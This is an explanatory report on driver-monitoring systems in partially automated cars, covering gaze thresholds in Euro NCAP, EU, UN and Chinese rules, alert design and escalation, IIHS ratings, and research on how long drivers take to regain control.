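Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides glances into "owl" and "lizard" movements. In an owl movement, the driver turns the whole head and the eyes follow. In a lizard movement, the head keeps facing forward and mainly the eyes move, as when a driver reads a phone held low behind the wheel. Lizard glances are harder to detect. If a system can no longer track the eyes but still tracks the head, it will miss every lizard glance, and Euro NCAP classes it as degraded.

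Sunglasses can hide the driver's eyes from the camera. The protocol requires the system to work through lenses that transmit more than 70 percent of the light. If they transmit less than 15 percent, the system may stop working, provided that it notifies the driver within ten seconds. These percentages apply at the wavelength the camera uses, so a lens that looks dark to a passenger may be clear enough for an infrared camera. The system may also stop working, with the same notice, when the obstruction is a hat, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash makeup or a hand at the top of the wheel. It must keep working when the driver has a face mask or beard. It must also work for all skin tones, for drivers from 16 to 80, for eye openings from 6 to 12 mm, and in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in daytime.

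Industry participants told TRL, a British transport research company, for its *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* that camera systems had improved greatly in two to three years, partly because developers had far more training data. They still found it challenging to make the systems work for all drivers. The participants have an interest in the technology, though admitting this difficulty makes their account more credible.

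Looking away, dozing and daydreaming may all contribute to the vigilance decrement. A good camera could detect the first two, but no improvement in the camera would let it detect a driver who daydreams while looking at the road.

Regulators have mostly accepted this gap. A preparatory report for the European Commission justified a rule about visual distraction by citing evidence that activities that take the eyes off the road, such as texting, appear to be the most dangerous. This is a reasonable starting point, but the ranking comes from research on drivers in general, and a car that steers itself changes how often the driver's mind wanders and what the driver has to notice.

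### AAA's comparison of wheel sensors and cameras

The American Automobile Association's (AAA) *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) compared camera-based and steering-wheel-based monitoring on a California toll road. Four researchers drove four cars with partial driving automation. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester monitored the driver with an infrared camera, while the Hyundai Santa Fe and Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. The Tesla had a cabin camera but did not use it to monitor the driver. AAA tested 2020 and 2021 models before Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

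The researchers took their hands off the wheel and acted out two kinds of inattention for ten minutes each, by day and by night. In one, they kept their heads up but looked at the bottom of the wheel. In the other, they turned their heads and eyes down toward the centre console. At each alert, they held the wheel and looked at the road for about five seconds, then started again. They drove behind a lead car while a colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic. In a third run, they tried to prevent alerts by occasionally moving the wheel, their heads or their eyes, without using any tools.

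| Average time between alerts | Camera | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inattention, both kinds | About 7 s | About 57 s |
| Trying to prevent alerts | 135 s | 339 s |

With fixed inattention, the cameras led to an alert about 50 seconds sooner. The Tesla's alert came consistently after 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai's took from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. The Subaru's came about four seconds sooner when the driver's head turned than when only the eyes moved, which is the owl and lizard difference again. Darkness had no notable effect on the cameras, but low sun on the driver's face modestly lengthened the time before an alert in the eyes-only test.

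AAA also reported that drivers were engaged about five times as much of the time with cameras, but this figure only reflects how often the alerts came, because the researchers counted exactly five seconds of engagement for every alert. An alert after 7 seconds gives 5/12, or 42 percent, and an alert after 57 seconds gives 5/62, or 8 percent. The researchers chose the five seconds themselves and cautioned against reading the percentages as an absolute measure. Ordinary drivers might look up for longer or shorter than that, and nobody measured how long they would.

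The cameras' advantage shrank from about eight times as fast to two and a half times when the researchers tried to evade them. But the two figures in the bottom row of the table describe different behavior. To avoid a camera alert, the driver had to glance at the road now and then, so the 135 seconds include some time spent looking at it. Drivers of the wheel-based cars could, in theory, have gone more than five minutes without looking at the road. In some runs they got no alerts, and since each run lasted only ten minutes, the average of 339 seconds may understate how long they could have continued.

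The study used two cars of each type and its testers were acting, so it can't establish a general figure for either technology. Still, the difference is large enough that a steering sensor is hard to defend as the only check on a driver's attention.

### Gaze thresholds in the EU rule

European law now requires a gaze monitor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) took effect for the type approval of new models on 7 July 2024, and FIA's *ADAC investigates sensors that could prevent crashes caused by fatigue or distraction* states that it extends to all new vehicles in 2026. In March 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations.

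The technical details are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The car must alert the driver when the gaze stays in a defined zone for too long:

- At 50 km/h and above, the limit is 3.5 seconds.
- At 20 km/h and above, it is 6 seconds.
- Conditions that make detection harder, which the manufacturer must declare, can add up to 1.5 seconds to either limit.

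In 3.5 seconds, a car covers 126 metres at 130 km/h and 49 metres at 50 km/h. Just below 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds, so a car can cover about 83 metres, further than at exactly 50 km/h.

The zone lies below a plane that slopes down 30 degrees from the driver's eyes. It excludes the windscreen and windows, with a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The lap, the footwell and most of the centre console fall inside it. The system doesn't have to alert a driver who stares out of a side window or holds a phone up in front of the windscreen, though manufacturers can choose to go beyond this minimum.

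The timer also measures each look away from the road separately. A driver who repeatedly reads a phone for 3 seconds and glances up for 1 second has their eyes off the road three-quarters of the time, but no look reaches 3.5 seconds. The rule requires manufacturers to ignore very brief interruptions to a look, with a minimum tolerance of 50 milliseconds, but lets them decide whether a 1-second glance up is brief enough to ignore.

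Approval tests are lenient in their choice of driver, who wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, unless the manufacturer agrees otherwise. For each spot in the cabin, the system fails only if it misses the gaze in the first test and both retests. Manufacturers must separately document repeated tests with a representative range of drivers, but the approval authority's own tests can leave out bearded drivers and people with glasses.

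The most important clause for partial driving automation allows the distraction warning to switch itself off while the car is steering and controlling its speed, as long as the assistance system has its own "appropriate" driver monitor. Drivers can also switch the warning off by hand, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

### Euro NCAP's criteria and how testers check them

Euro NCAP has no legal power, but manufacturers want its stars. Its 2026 criteria cover more of what drivers do:

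| | EU rule | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 3.5 s from 50 km/h, 6 s from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 s, from 20 km/h |
| Repeated short looks | No requirement | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Phone in front of the windscreen | Outside the zone | Points for detecting it |
| Closed eyes | Outside this rule | 1 to 2 s counts as a microsleep, 3 s as sleep |

A driver who alternates 3 seconds on the phone with 1 second on the road would reach the 10-second total for looking away after 13 seconds. This assumes that one second of looking at the road is too short to reset the count. Euro NCAP says the count should reset only when the driver has had time to take in the situation fully. Manufacturers may also use other ways of detecting repeated glances.

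Where the driver looks affects how the car should react. Euro NCAP gives points for an alert when the driver looks too long at the passenger's face or the footwell. For a long look at a mirror, it rewards only earlier automatic braking or lane support, presumably because an alert would annoy someone who is checking the traffic. Euro NCAP is inferring the purpose of a glance from its location, so it treats looking in a mirror to check one's hair as part of driving.

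When partial automation is on, Euro NCAP's assisted-driving protocol lets manufacturers wait up to one and a half times as long as in manual driving before alerting a driver who looks away, for instance 4.5 seconds instead of 3. In at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic, the alerts must come as early as in manual driving. The longer wait is defensible because a long look away is less immediately dangerous when the car holds its lane. But drivers are most tempted to look away when using automation, and their attention matters most in the few seconds when the automation makes a mistake. The protocol is stricter about blocked cameras, and a car earns the relevant points only if it ends the assistance within ten seconds when it can no longer monitor the driver.

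Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the manufacturer submits a file that provides much of the evidence, and a laboratory then tests a random selection of its claims. A test driver, wearing one randomly chosen item from a list of accessories, looks at a set spot for up to five seconds. An owl movement, made mainly with the head, may take no more than 0.48 seconds, and a lizard movement, made mainly with the eyes, no more than 0.16 seconds. To test sleep detection, the driver closes their eyes while keeping their head upright. If the camera is mounted at the instrument cluster, the laboratory also uses a hand on the wheel to block it and checks whether the car reports the problem.

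These tests are repeatable, and they make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a system for one known driver. They are also more controlled than real driving. The driver acts out each lapse on cue, there is no rain, and the laboratory must avoid driving toward or away from direct sun, even though low sun was the only lighting condition that slowed the cameras in AAA's trial. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's documentation and reserves the right to investigate.

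Other testers have used similar methods. Kelley Blue Book's *Testing agency driver attention monitors are terrible* reports on IIHS ratings of partial automation. Testers blocked the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. No system earned the top rating, and a Lexus system came closest, with "acceptable". For *Driver monitoring systems 2025*, the British car magazine What Car? sent a driver round a route twice. On the first run the driver concentrated fully, so any distraction alert was false. On the second, the driver looked for up to five seconds at the infotainment screen, out of the side window and into their lap. The top-rated Mazda CX-80 gave no false distraction alerts on the first run.

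One lap is too short to estimate a false alarm rate, and even a low rate can make most alerts false if drivers are attentive most of the time. But a lap with an attentive driver can reveal false alarms, which AAA's comparison did not test for. AAA's drivers were inattentive by design, so a system that sounded constantly would have scored well. Euro NCAP's testers now note irrelevant alerts during a drive on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if the problem is serious.

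In an IIHS survey reported by Dealerfloor, a South African motor trade site, 87 percent of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners said they used the brand's DriverFocus camera all or most of the time, which is some evidence that it does not bother them too much. There is no comparable survey of ships' officers, but MAIB's list of bypassed alarms suggests they are less tolerant of a device that requires a button press every few minutes.

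## How alerts are designed and escalated

A camera can detect within seconds that a driver is reading a phone, but the car must then get the driver's attention. A driver looking at their lap will miss even a bright, easily understood dashboard icon. Designers have to choose where an alert appears, which senses it reaches, how strong it is at first, and what the machine does if nobody responds.

### What makes a signal noticeable

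The position of a light matters a great deal because people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. At the edge of their vision, they can't read a message and are slower to notice a light. They notice change there better than detail, so a lamp that comes on suddenly, flashes or moves attracts the eye more than a steady one, provided that it stands out from its background. Sunlight can wash out a lamp that looks glaring at night. A flashing light is also less useful among other flashing lights and messages, which was part of the Australian train driver's complaint about the vigilance light.

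A sound reaches operators wherever they are looking, but it competes with engines, radios and conversation. Roy Patterson's *Guidelines for Auditory Warning Systems on Civil Aircraft* (1982) recommends that warnings be 15 to 25 decibels above their masked threshold, the level at which background noise just hides them. Pilots may miss a quieter warning, while a louder one can startle them and drown out the conversation they need to solve the problem. A chime with a fixed volume can fall outside that range when the background noise changes. If faster driving raises the masked threshold in a car from 55 to 70 decibels, a 75-decibel chime goes from 20 decibels above the threshold to 5.

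Operators can feel a vibrating alert in noise and in any light, but only if they are touching the part that vibrates. A vibrating steering wheel can't alert a driver whose hands are in their lap, so some carmakers put the vibration motor in the seat.

Designers can combine several types of signal in one alert. When IIHS (2022) announced its plan to rate the safeguards on partial driving automation, it said that drivers are more likely to notice and respond to an alert that comes in more forms, such as chimes, vibrations, brake pulses and a tug on the seat belt.

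In *Evaluating Multimodal Driver Displays of Varying Urgency* (2013), Politis, Brewster and Pollick tested 21 driver warnings, which used all seven possible combinations of sound, light and vibration at three levels of urgency. In one experiment, participants rated how urgent and how annoying the warnings felt. In the other, the researchers timed how quickly participants recognised the warnings while driving in a simulator. Participants responded faster to warnings that used more senses, and both faster and more accurately to the more urgent designs. They also found these warnings more annoying, but annoyance increased less than perceived urgency did.

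This result supports alerting drivers through several senses when a fast response matters. But the participants knew that warnings would come and that their task was to recognise them. The experiment can't show how many warnings drivers would miss while absorbed in their phones, or how the same drivers would respond after a year of such warnings.

### Lights that only attract attention

An airliner has dozens of lights for separate faults, and no pilot can keep them all in view. The *master caution* is a single amber light in front of each pilot that comes on when any of many faults occurs. The pilot then checks another display to see which system has the fault. Pressing the master light puts it out, so it can come on again for the next fault. US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes now require warnings and cautions to reach at least two senses, so designers often add a tone or a spoken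 message.

Designers can put one conspicuous light in the best position and show the details elsewhere. The pilot then has to take an extra step to find out what is wrong, because the light indicates only that something needs attention. If a second fault occurs before the pilot has reset the light, the light doesn't change.

Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free driving assistance, alerts the driver with a light bar in the top of the steering wheel rim. The bar is green while the system is steering, flashes green when the driver has looked away from the road for too long, and flashes red when the driver must take over. It is close to the driver's normal line of sight, so a driver who looks at it has the road almost in view, whereas an icon low on the central screen would draw the driver's eyes away from the road.

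### Alarms that pilots missed or misread

Operators can miss even a clearly audible alarm when they are busy. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Dehais and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings each in a flight simulator. An alarm sounded during both, but in one the pilot was also dealing with windshear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous close to the ground. All 28 noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, but 11 (39 percent) did not report it or react to it appropriately in the landing with windshear.

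The same pilots had noticed the alarm in the easier landing, so poor hearing is an unlikely explanation. Dehais and colleagues call this failure to notice the alarm inattentional deafness. Some of the 11 may instead have heard the alarm and ignored it to deal with the wind, and it is hard to tell from a pilot's behavior which happened. The sample is also small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 24 to 58 percent.

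The order of the landings seems to have mattered. Only three of the 11 had flown the easier landing first, so the alarm first sounded for the other eight while they were dealing with windshear. Recent experience of an alarm may therefore make it easier to notice under pressure. Supervisors of reliable automation rarely get that experience, and their first real alarm may well come when something else is already going wrong.

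The crew of Helios Airways Flight 522 noticed their alarm but misunderstood it. On 14 August 2005, their Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual, and the cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. At about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn that the cabin pressure was too low. On the ground, the same horn warned that the pilots had not set the aircraft correctly for take-off.

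After the horn sounded, the crew disconnected the autopilot, then pulled the thrust levers back and pushed them forward again. From these actions, Greece's Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board (2006) concluded that they had mistaken the horn for the take-off warning.

The master caution also came on. The board thought the crew had possibly traced it to inadequate cooling of electronic equipment and had not found its second cause, the release of the passengers' oxygen masks. Lack of oxygen then left the pilots less and less able to recognise their mistake. The aircraft flew on under automatic control until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

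The crew needed a signal that identified the problem. A louder horn would not have helped, because they had already heard the horn and acted on it. Nor would a button to acknowledge it, since they would probably have pressed it for the wrong reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration later required separate warning lights for the two conditions on 737s.

### Why alerts start mildly

Most systems use *escalation*, starting with a mild alert and moving to a stronger one if the driver doesn't respond. Even if strong alerts get faster responses, designers usually avoid starting with one because car sensors often misjudge drivers, and a driver who is watching the road with relaxed hands will resent a siren. A sudden loud sound can also startle someone into braking or steering sharply.

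Escalation also helps separate inattentive drivers from attentive ones. Suppose cars give 100 mild alerts, 80 of them to attentive drivers. If 95 percent of the attentive drivers respond, and half of the inattentive ones do, the cars give a stronger alert to 4 attentive drivers and 10 inattentive ones. The share of alerts that go to inattentive drivers rises from 20 percent to 71 percent, so the stronger alert can be much more unpleasant without annoying many attentive drivers.

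Starting with a mild alert delays the stronger one, and a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres in every three seconds of delay. United Nations Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, limits how long a car with driver assistance may spend on each stage. The table shows these limits for a driver who looks away and does not look back, alongside the times in a draft of China's new national standard and those that a US rating programme requires for its best marks.

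| Latest time after the driver looks away, with distance at 120 km/h | UN Regulation 171 | Chinese draft | Best marks in the US programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 s, 167 m | 5 s, 167 m | 10 s, 333 m |
| Stronger alert | 8 s, 267 m | 8 s, 267 m | 20 s, 667 m |
| Instruction to take control | 13 s, 433 m | 13 s, 433 m | Not required |
| Car begins to intervene | 18 s, 600 m | 23 s, 767 m | 35 s, 1,167 m |

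Suppose a driver looks down 300 metres from a stationary queue. Under the UN times, the first alert may come with 133 metres left. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 69 metres to stop, so the driver has 64 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to look up, understand the situation and press the brake. The stronger alert comes 33 metres from the queue, too late to stop. The later alerts help only if the road stays clear for longer. To respond to the queue itself, the car needs a hazard alert or automatic emergency braking.

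### The UN regulation

The regulation requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must display a hands-on request within five seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel. It may wait another five seconds if it confirms that the driver is looking where they should. The first request may be purely visual, but sound or vibration must follow within ten seconds if the hands stay off.

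An eyes-on request must use a second sense from the start, unless the car can ensure that the driver has seen the visual part. A driver who is looking away may not see an icon. The next step, a "direct control alert", instructs the driver to take over the steering, or both the steering and the speed. If the driver remains disengaged, the car must begin its "driver unavailability response" within ten seconds of the first stronger alert. If the driver watches the road but keeps both hands off the wheel, the response can come as late as 30 seconds after letting go, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 1,000 metres.

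These upper limits are rather generous, though carmakers can skip stages or start with a later one. Where this monitoring replaces the European distraction warning described earlier, the limit rises from 3.5 seconds to 5, so a car at 120 km/h can travel another 50 metres before the driver is warned.

The driver can end an eyes-on request easily too. The United Nations regulation accepts a look at any area relevant to driving, for a "sufficient duration" that depends on the situation but may be as short as 200 milliseconds. A driver could hardly take in a busy road in that time. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look back or giving the next alert immediately, but it leaves the details to them.

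The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that delegates have endorsed hands-off driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the car starts without the driver's confirmation. The council, a road safety group, calls the technology risky. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists further draft amendments to the visual engagement criteria, the driver unavailability response, and the conditions for withholding a hands-on request. Allowing hands-off driving removes one of the car's two regular checks on the driver, leaving only the camera.

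### China's standard

China has made its rules for assisted driving a mandatory national standard, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Combined driving assistance, which the standard covers, is in 70 percent of new passenger cars in China in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The standard divides the systems into three classes: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane, and navigation-assisted, which can follow a route.

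The Chinese draft has the same stages as the UN regulation and most of the same times. Its last warning is stronger because it must combine light, sound and a touch signal such as vibration, while the UN regulation requires only light and one other type of signal. But the final ten seconds start at that last warning under the draft, rather than at the first stronger alert as in the UN regulation. A driver who keeps looking away can therefore travel five seconds longer under the draft, or 167 metres farther at 120 km/h, before the car intervenes.

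A larger difference is that the draft exempts basic single-lane and multi-lane systems from the rule that triggers an automatic intervention, and requires only that their final warning last at least ten seconds. It is reasonable to expect more of navigation-assisted systems because they can do more, but a driver can fall asleep just as easily while using a basic system, and continuing the warning does nothing for someone who has lost consciousness.

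The published standard may differ from the draft on these points. An April version gave newly approved models 13 months after the effective date to comply and existing models 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final standard kept those periods, they end in February 2028 and February 2029.

### Slowing, stopping and calling for help

When an operator does not respond to any alert, the system can call someone else, act by itself, or do both. A ship's watch alarm only calls someone else. Help cannot reach a moving car in time to prevent a crash, but a call can get an ambulance to a driver who has had a stroke. Carmakers therefore combine the call with slowing the car.

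Slowing the car also serves as an alert. A driver who has tuned out chimes will probably feel the deceleration, and a passenger may wake the driver or complain.

Stopping is more dangerous. The Chinese draft limits braking to 4 metres per second squared when the car stops in its own lane, unless harder braking is needed to avoid a collision. From 120 km/h, stopping within that limit takes at least 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. With the 767 metres already travelled, the total is about 900 metres. The car is then standing in a lane where other drivers expect traffic to move at 120 km/h, and a driver 300 metres behind has nine seconds to notice it.

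Moving to the hard shoulder reduces this risk, but the car must be able to detect what is beside and behind it. The United Nations regulation requires this ability only of systems that already offer driver-confirmed or car-initiated lane changes. On a highway, these systems must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane where this is possible and safe. The Chinese draft adds conditions, including that the lane change must be expected to finish before the car stops. It also requires hazard lights from the start of the intervention, except during a lane change, when the turn signal replaces them.

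Whether an unsupervised car should stop while it is keeping its lane without trouble depends on how long the automation can manage alone. Partial driving automation relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, so a car with nobody supervising it may reach a situation it can't handle at full speed. Slowing to a crawl with hazard lights on reduces the force of any crash but still obstructs traffic. Pulling onto a shoulder is better than crawling or continuing at full speed, if the car can get there safely. None of these rules rests on published figures comparing the crashes such stops cause with the crashes they prevent, so the choice of when to stop remains a judgement.

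### Lockout and deliberate misuse

An alert can help a driver who wants to pay attention but has lost focus. It has much less effect on someone who has decided to watch a film, because that driver can respond with a moment's effort and keep watching. IIHS reports that people have watched videos, played phone games and napped while their cars sped along highways. US investigators found that the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot had most likely been distracted by a phone game in a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California.

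*Lockout* withdraws the automation after the driver has ignored alerts. This stops the driver from continuing to misuse it, and gives a driver who values the automation a reason to respond earlier.

Rules differ on when to lock a driver out of the system. The United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to prevent reactivation until the next engine start if prolonged disengagement has led to more than one driver unavailability response. A driver can therefore ignore one full sequence of alerts and keep the system, and can end a later lockout by pulling over and restarting the car. An earlier Chinese draft, reported in Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, would have disabled the system for at least 30 minutes after ineffective warnings. Tesla also suspends repeat offenders for longer than a single trip.

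Lockout carries its own safety risk. A driver who ignored alerts because of exhaustion loses lane centring for the rest of the journey, which could make drifting off the road more likely, even though emergency braking and lane departure protection can stay on. Lockout is easier to justify for a driver who was using a phone, but the car can't always distinguish phone use from exhaustion.

The timing of a lockout matters because a car that stops steering while the driver is inattentive creates the danger the lockout is meant to prevent. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) therefore requires the system to keep steering and controlling speed until the driver has resumed control, and only then to lock the driver out of the automation.

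Drivers can also avoid lockout by responding just before it takes effect. A driver who answers the first alert every time never reaches the later stages, as drivers in an IIHS trial with Teslas learned. To deter this, the car would have to count every alert it gives during a trip, including those the driver answers.

### The IIHS ratings

IIHS turned these ideas into a test programme that rates seven parts of a system as good, acceptable, marginal or poor and gives penalty points for shortcomings. Three of the seven directly concern attention: driver monitoring, attention reminders and what happens in an emergency.

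To test the reminders and the emergency response, a driver on a straight road in daylight looks down at the centre of the steering wheel while holding a smartphone-sized foam block in both hands. A colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic. The system earns a good rating for reminders if it alerts the driver through two senses within 10 seconds, and then adds a third or begins to slow the car within 20. For an acceptable rating, the limits are 15 and 30 seconds. A system that takes more than 15 seconds to give a two-sense alert is rated poor. The Tesla in AAA's earlier comparison took 37 to 39 seconds to give its first alert, which is far too slow by this standard.

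To earn a good rating from IIHS for its emergency response, a car must start slowing within 35 seconds, either to a stop or to no more than 10 mph. It must also call a manufacturer's service or the emergency services for help, and lock the driver out of the automated system until they restart the car. The tester ends the run after the car has slowed by 10 mph, so the test does not show how safely it comes to a stop. IIHS relies on the manufacturer to confirm the call and the lockout.

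The programme checks driver monitoring separately. In one test, testers strap up to five one-pound weights to the steering wheel to see whether the system still notices that nobody is holding it. To earn a good monitoring rating, a system must detect the driver's eyes, head and hands. But IIHS acknowledged in its 2022 plan that no technology can determine whether a person's mind is on driving.

The table shows how many penalty points each rating costs, and how the total translates into an overall rating:

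| Part of the system | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt and other safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Monitoring, reminders and emergency response (points for each of the three) | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Shared steering | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Automatic restart after a stop | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane changes made by the car | 5 | – | – | 0 |
| **Total for the overall rating** | 50 or more | 30–49 | 10–29 | 0–9 |

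The 2022 plan required a lockout for a good rating, but under the final scoring, a system that lacks only the lockout loses five points and can still be rated good overall. A system that fails at least three of the six safety feature tests gets 50 points and a poor rating, however well it monitors the driver. Those tests check, for instance, whether a driver can use the automation with the seat belt unfastened or with automatic emergency braking switched off.

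IIHS expected to publish its first results in 2022 but released them in March 2024. *Most Automakers Get Poor IIHS Rating for Driver Monitoring Systems* (Smith, 2024) reports that the Lexus system mentioned earlier was the only one rated acceptable among 14 systems from nine carmakers. One system from General Motors and one from Nissan were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor.

The results are a fair criticism of the industry, but they also reflect tests of safety features, so they do not show that 11 systems had poor attention reminders. Alexandra Mueller, the IIHS scientist in charge of the programme, said that the shortcomings varied between systems. Many did not adequately monitor whether drivers were looking at the road or ready to take control, and many gave reminders that were too late or too weak. Many also worked with seat belts unfastened.

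At least one system did well in each part of the test. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that carmakers already had the fixes available and that some needed only a software update. That is plausible for the timing of an alert or a lockout, but less so for a car without a camera, since no update can enable a torque sensor to detect where the driver is looking.

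## From noticing an alert to regaining control

The IIHS tests measure how soon a car alerts an inattentive driver. A driver who notices the alert still has to look up, put their hands on the wheel, understand what is happening, choose what to do, and do it well. These steps can overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before knowing why.

Researchers can time only some of these steps. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four measures: the time until the driver's gaze responds, until the eyes are on the road, until the hands are on the wheel, and until the driver intervenes. The last is called *takeover time*. Many studies stop timing when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 percent. None of these measures records when the driver understands the situation.

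The time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel is an especially poor guide to how well they understand the traffic situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which drivers took about as long to get their hands ready whatever the traffic situation. Some situations are harder to understand than others, so a time that stays the same across them can't measure understanding. Liang and colleagues suggest that reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex.

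Looking at a hazard does not guarantee a prompt response either. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared drivers who steered themselves with drivers who supervised partial automation. The supervising drivers were not reliably slower to first look at a hazard, but they began to brake or steer significantly later and came closer to a collision. Part of the delay may be the time it takes to move the hands and feet to the controls.

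### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how long drivers take when nothing is urgent.

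The table shows how much average takeover time changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the automation reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Driver doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
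| Driver able to anticipate the request to take over | −0.54 s |
| Any request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The estimates for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

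Drivers take longer to regain control when they have more time available, partly because they check the mirrors and settle into position before they act. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care, and a short one can mean that the driver braked or swerved in a panic. So Zhang and colleagues advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of aiming for the lowest possible average takeover time.

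These averages are probably too short for a supervisor's first real emergency. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and people respond about a second faster the second time. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less pressure to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, but those cases probably involved trained test drivers, who would be much better prepared than ordinary owners.

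The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic had 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle and took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about one driver in 20 would need more than 6 seconds, and about one in 60 would need more than the 7 seconds available.

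### How much time drivers need afterwards

Takeover time ends with the driver's first real use of the controls, but the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues divide the time available, which they call the time budget, into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to steer or brake, once the driver has taken over, before the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what the automation can handle. Data from ten experiments give an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds in the time budgets that researchers recommended. By this estimate, a driver needs more than twice as much time after taking over as to take over.

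The true figure could be higher. In eight of those ten experiments, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers had not found the point at which more time stopped helping. But a driver who is alerted very early may look up, see nothing wrong, and take the alert for a false alarm.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) measures the quality of a takeover separately from its speed. The experiment recorded how close drivers came to a collision, how sharply they braked and steered, and how risky they said the takeover felt.

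Steering can remain unsteady for much longer than the time budgets in these experiments. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off, more than ten times the average takeover time. Unsteady steering may do no harm on an empty road, but it would leave the driver poorly prepared to deal with a second hazard.

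### Drivers who were watching the road and still crashed

An attention reminder can prevent a crash only if the driver also realises that the car won't deal with the hazard itself. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo employees who did not develop driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 on a test track as it steered itself and followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h.

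The automation drove almost faultlessly for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or a stationary balloon car, leaving the driver about three seconds, or 58 metres, from it. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the Volvo would need 24 metres to stop, so the driver had about 1.8 seconds to decide to brake. The obstacle had been visible earlier, from a curve 14 seconds away.

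In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically, so nobody crashed.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake or warn the driver about the obstacle. All 76 drivers received a reminder if they looked away for too long, and the limit for a single look away was 3.4 seconds. The 16 people in the second experiment also read a two-page manual about their duty to supervise. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, in which they were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

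The reminders worked as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these drivers looked at the road an average of 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the obstacle.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
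| Training | Eyes | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

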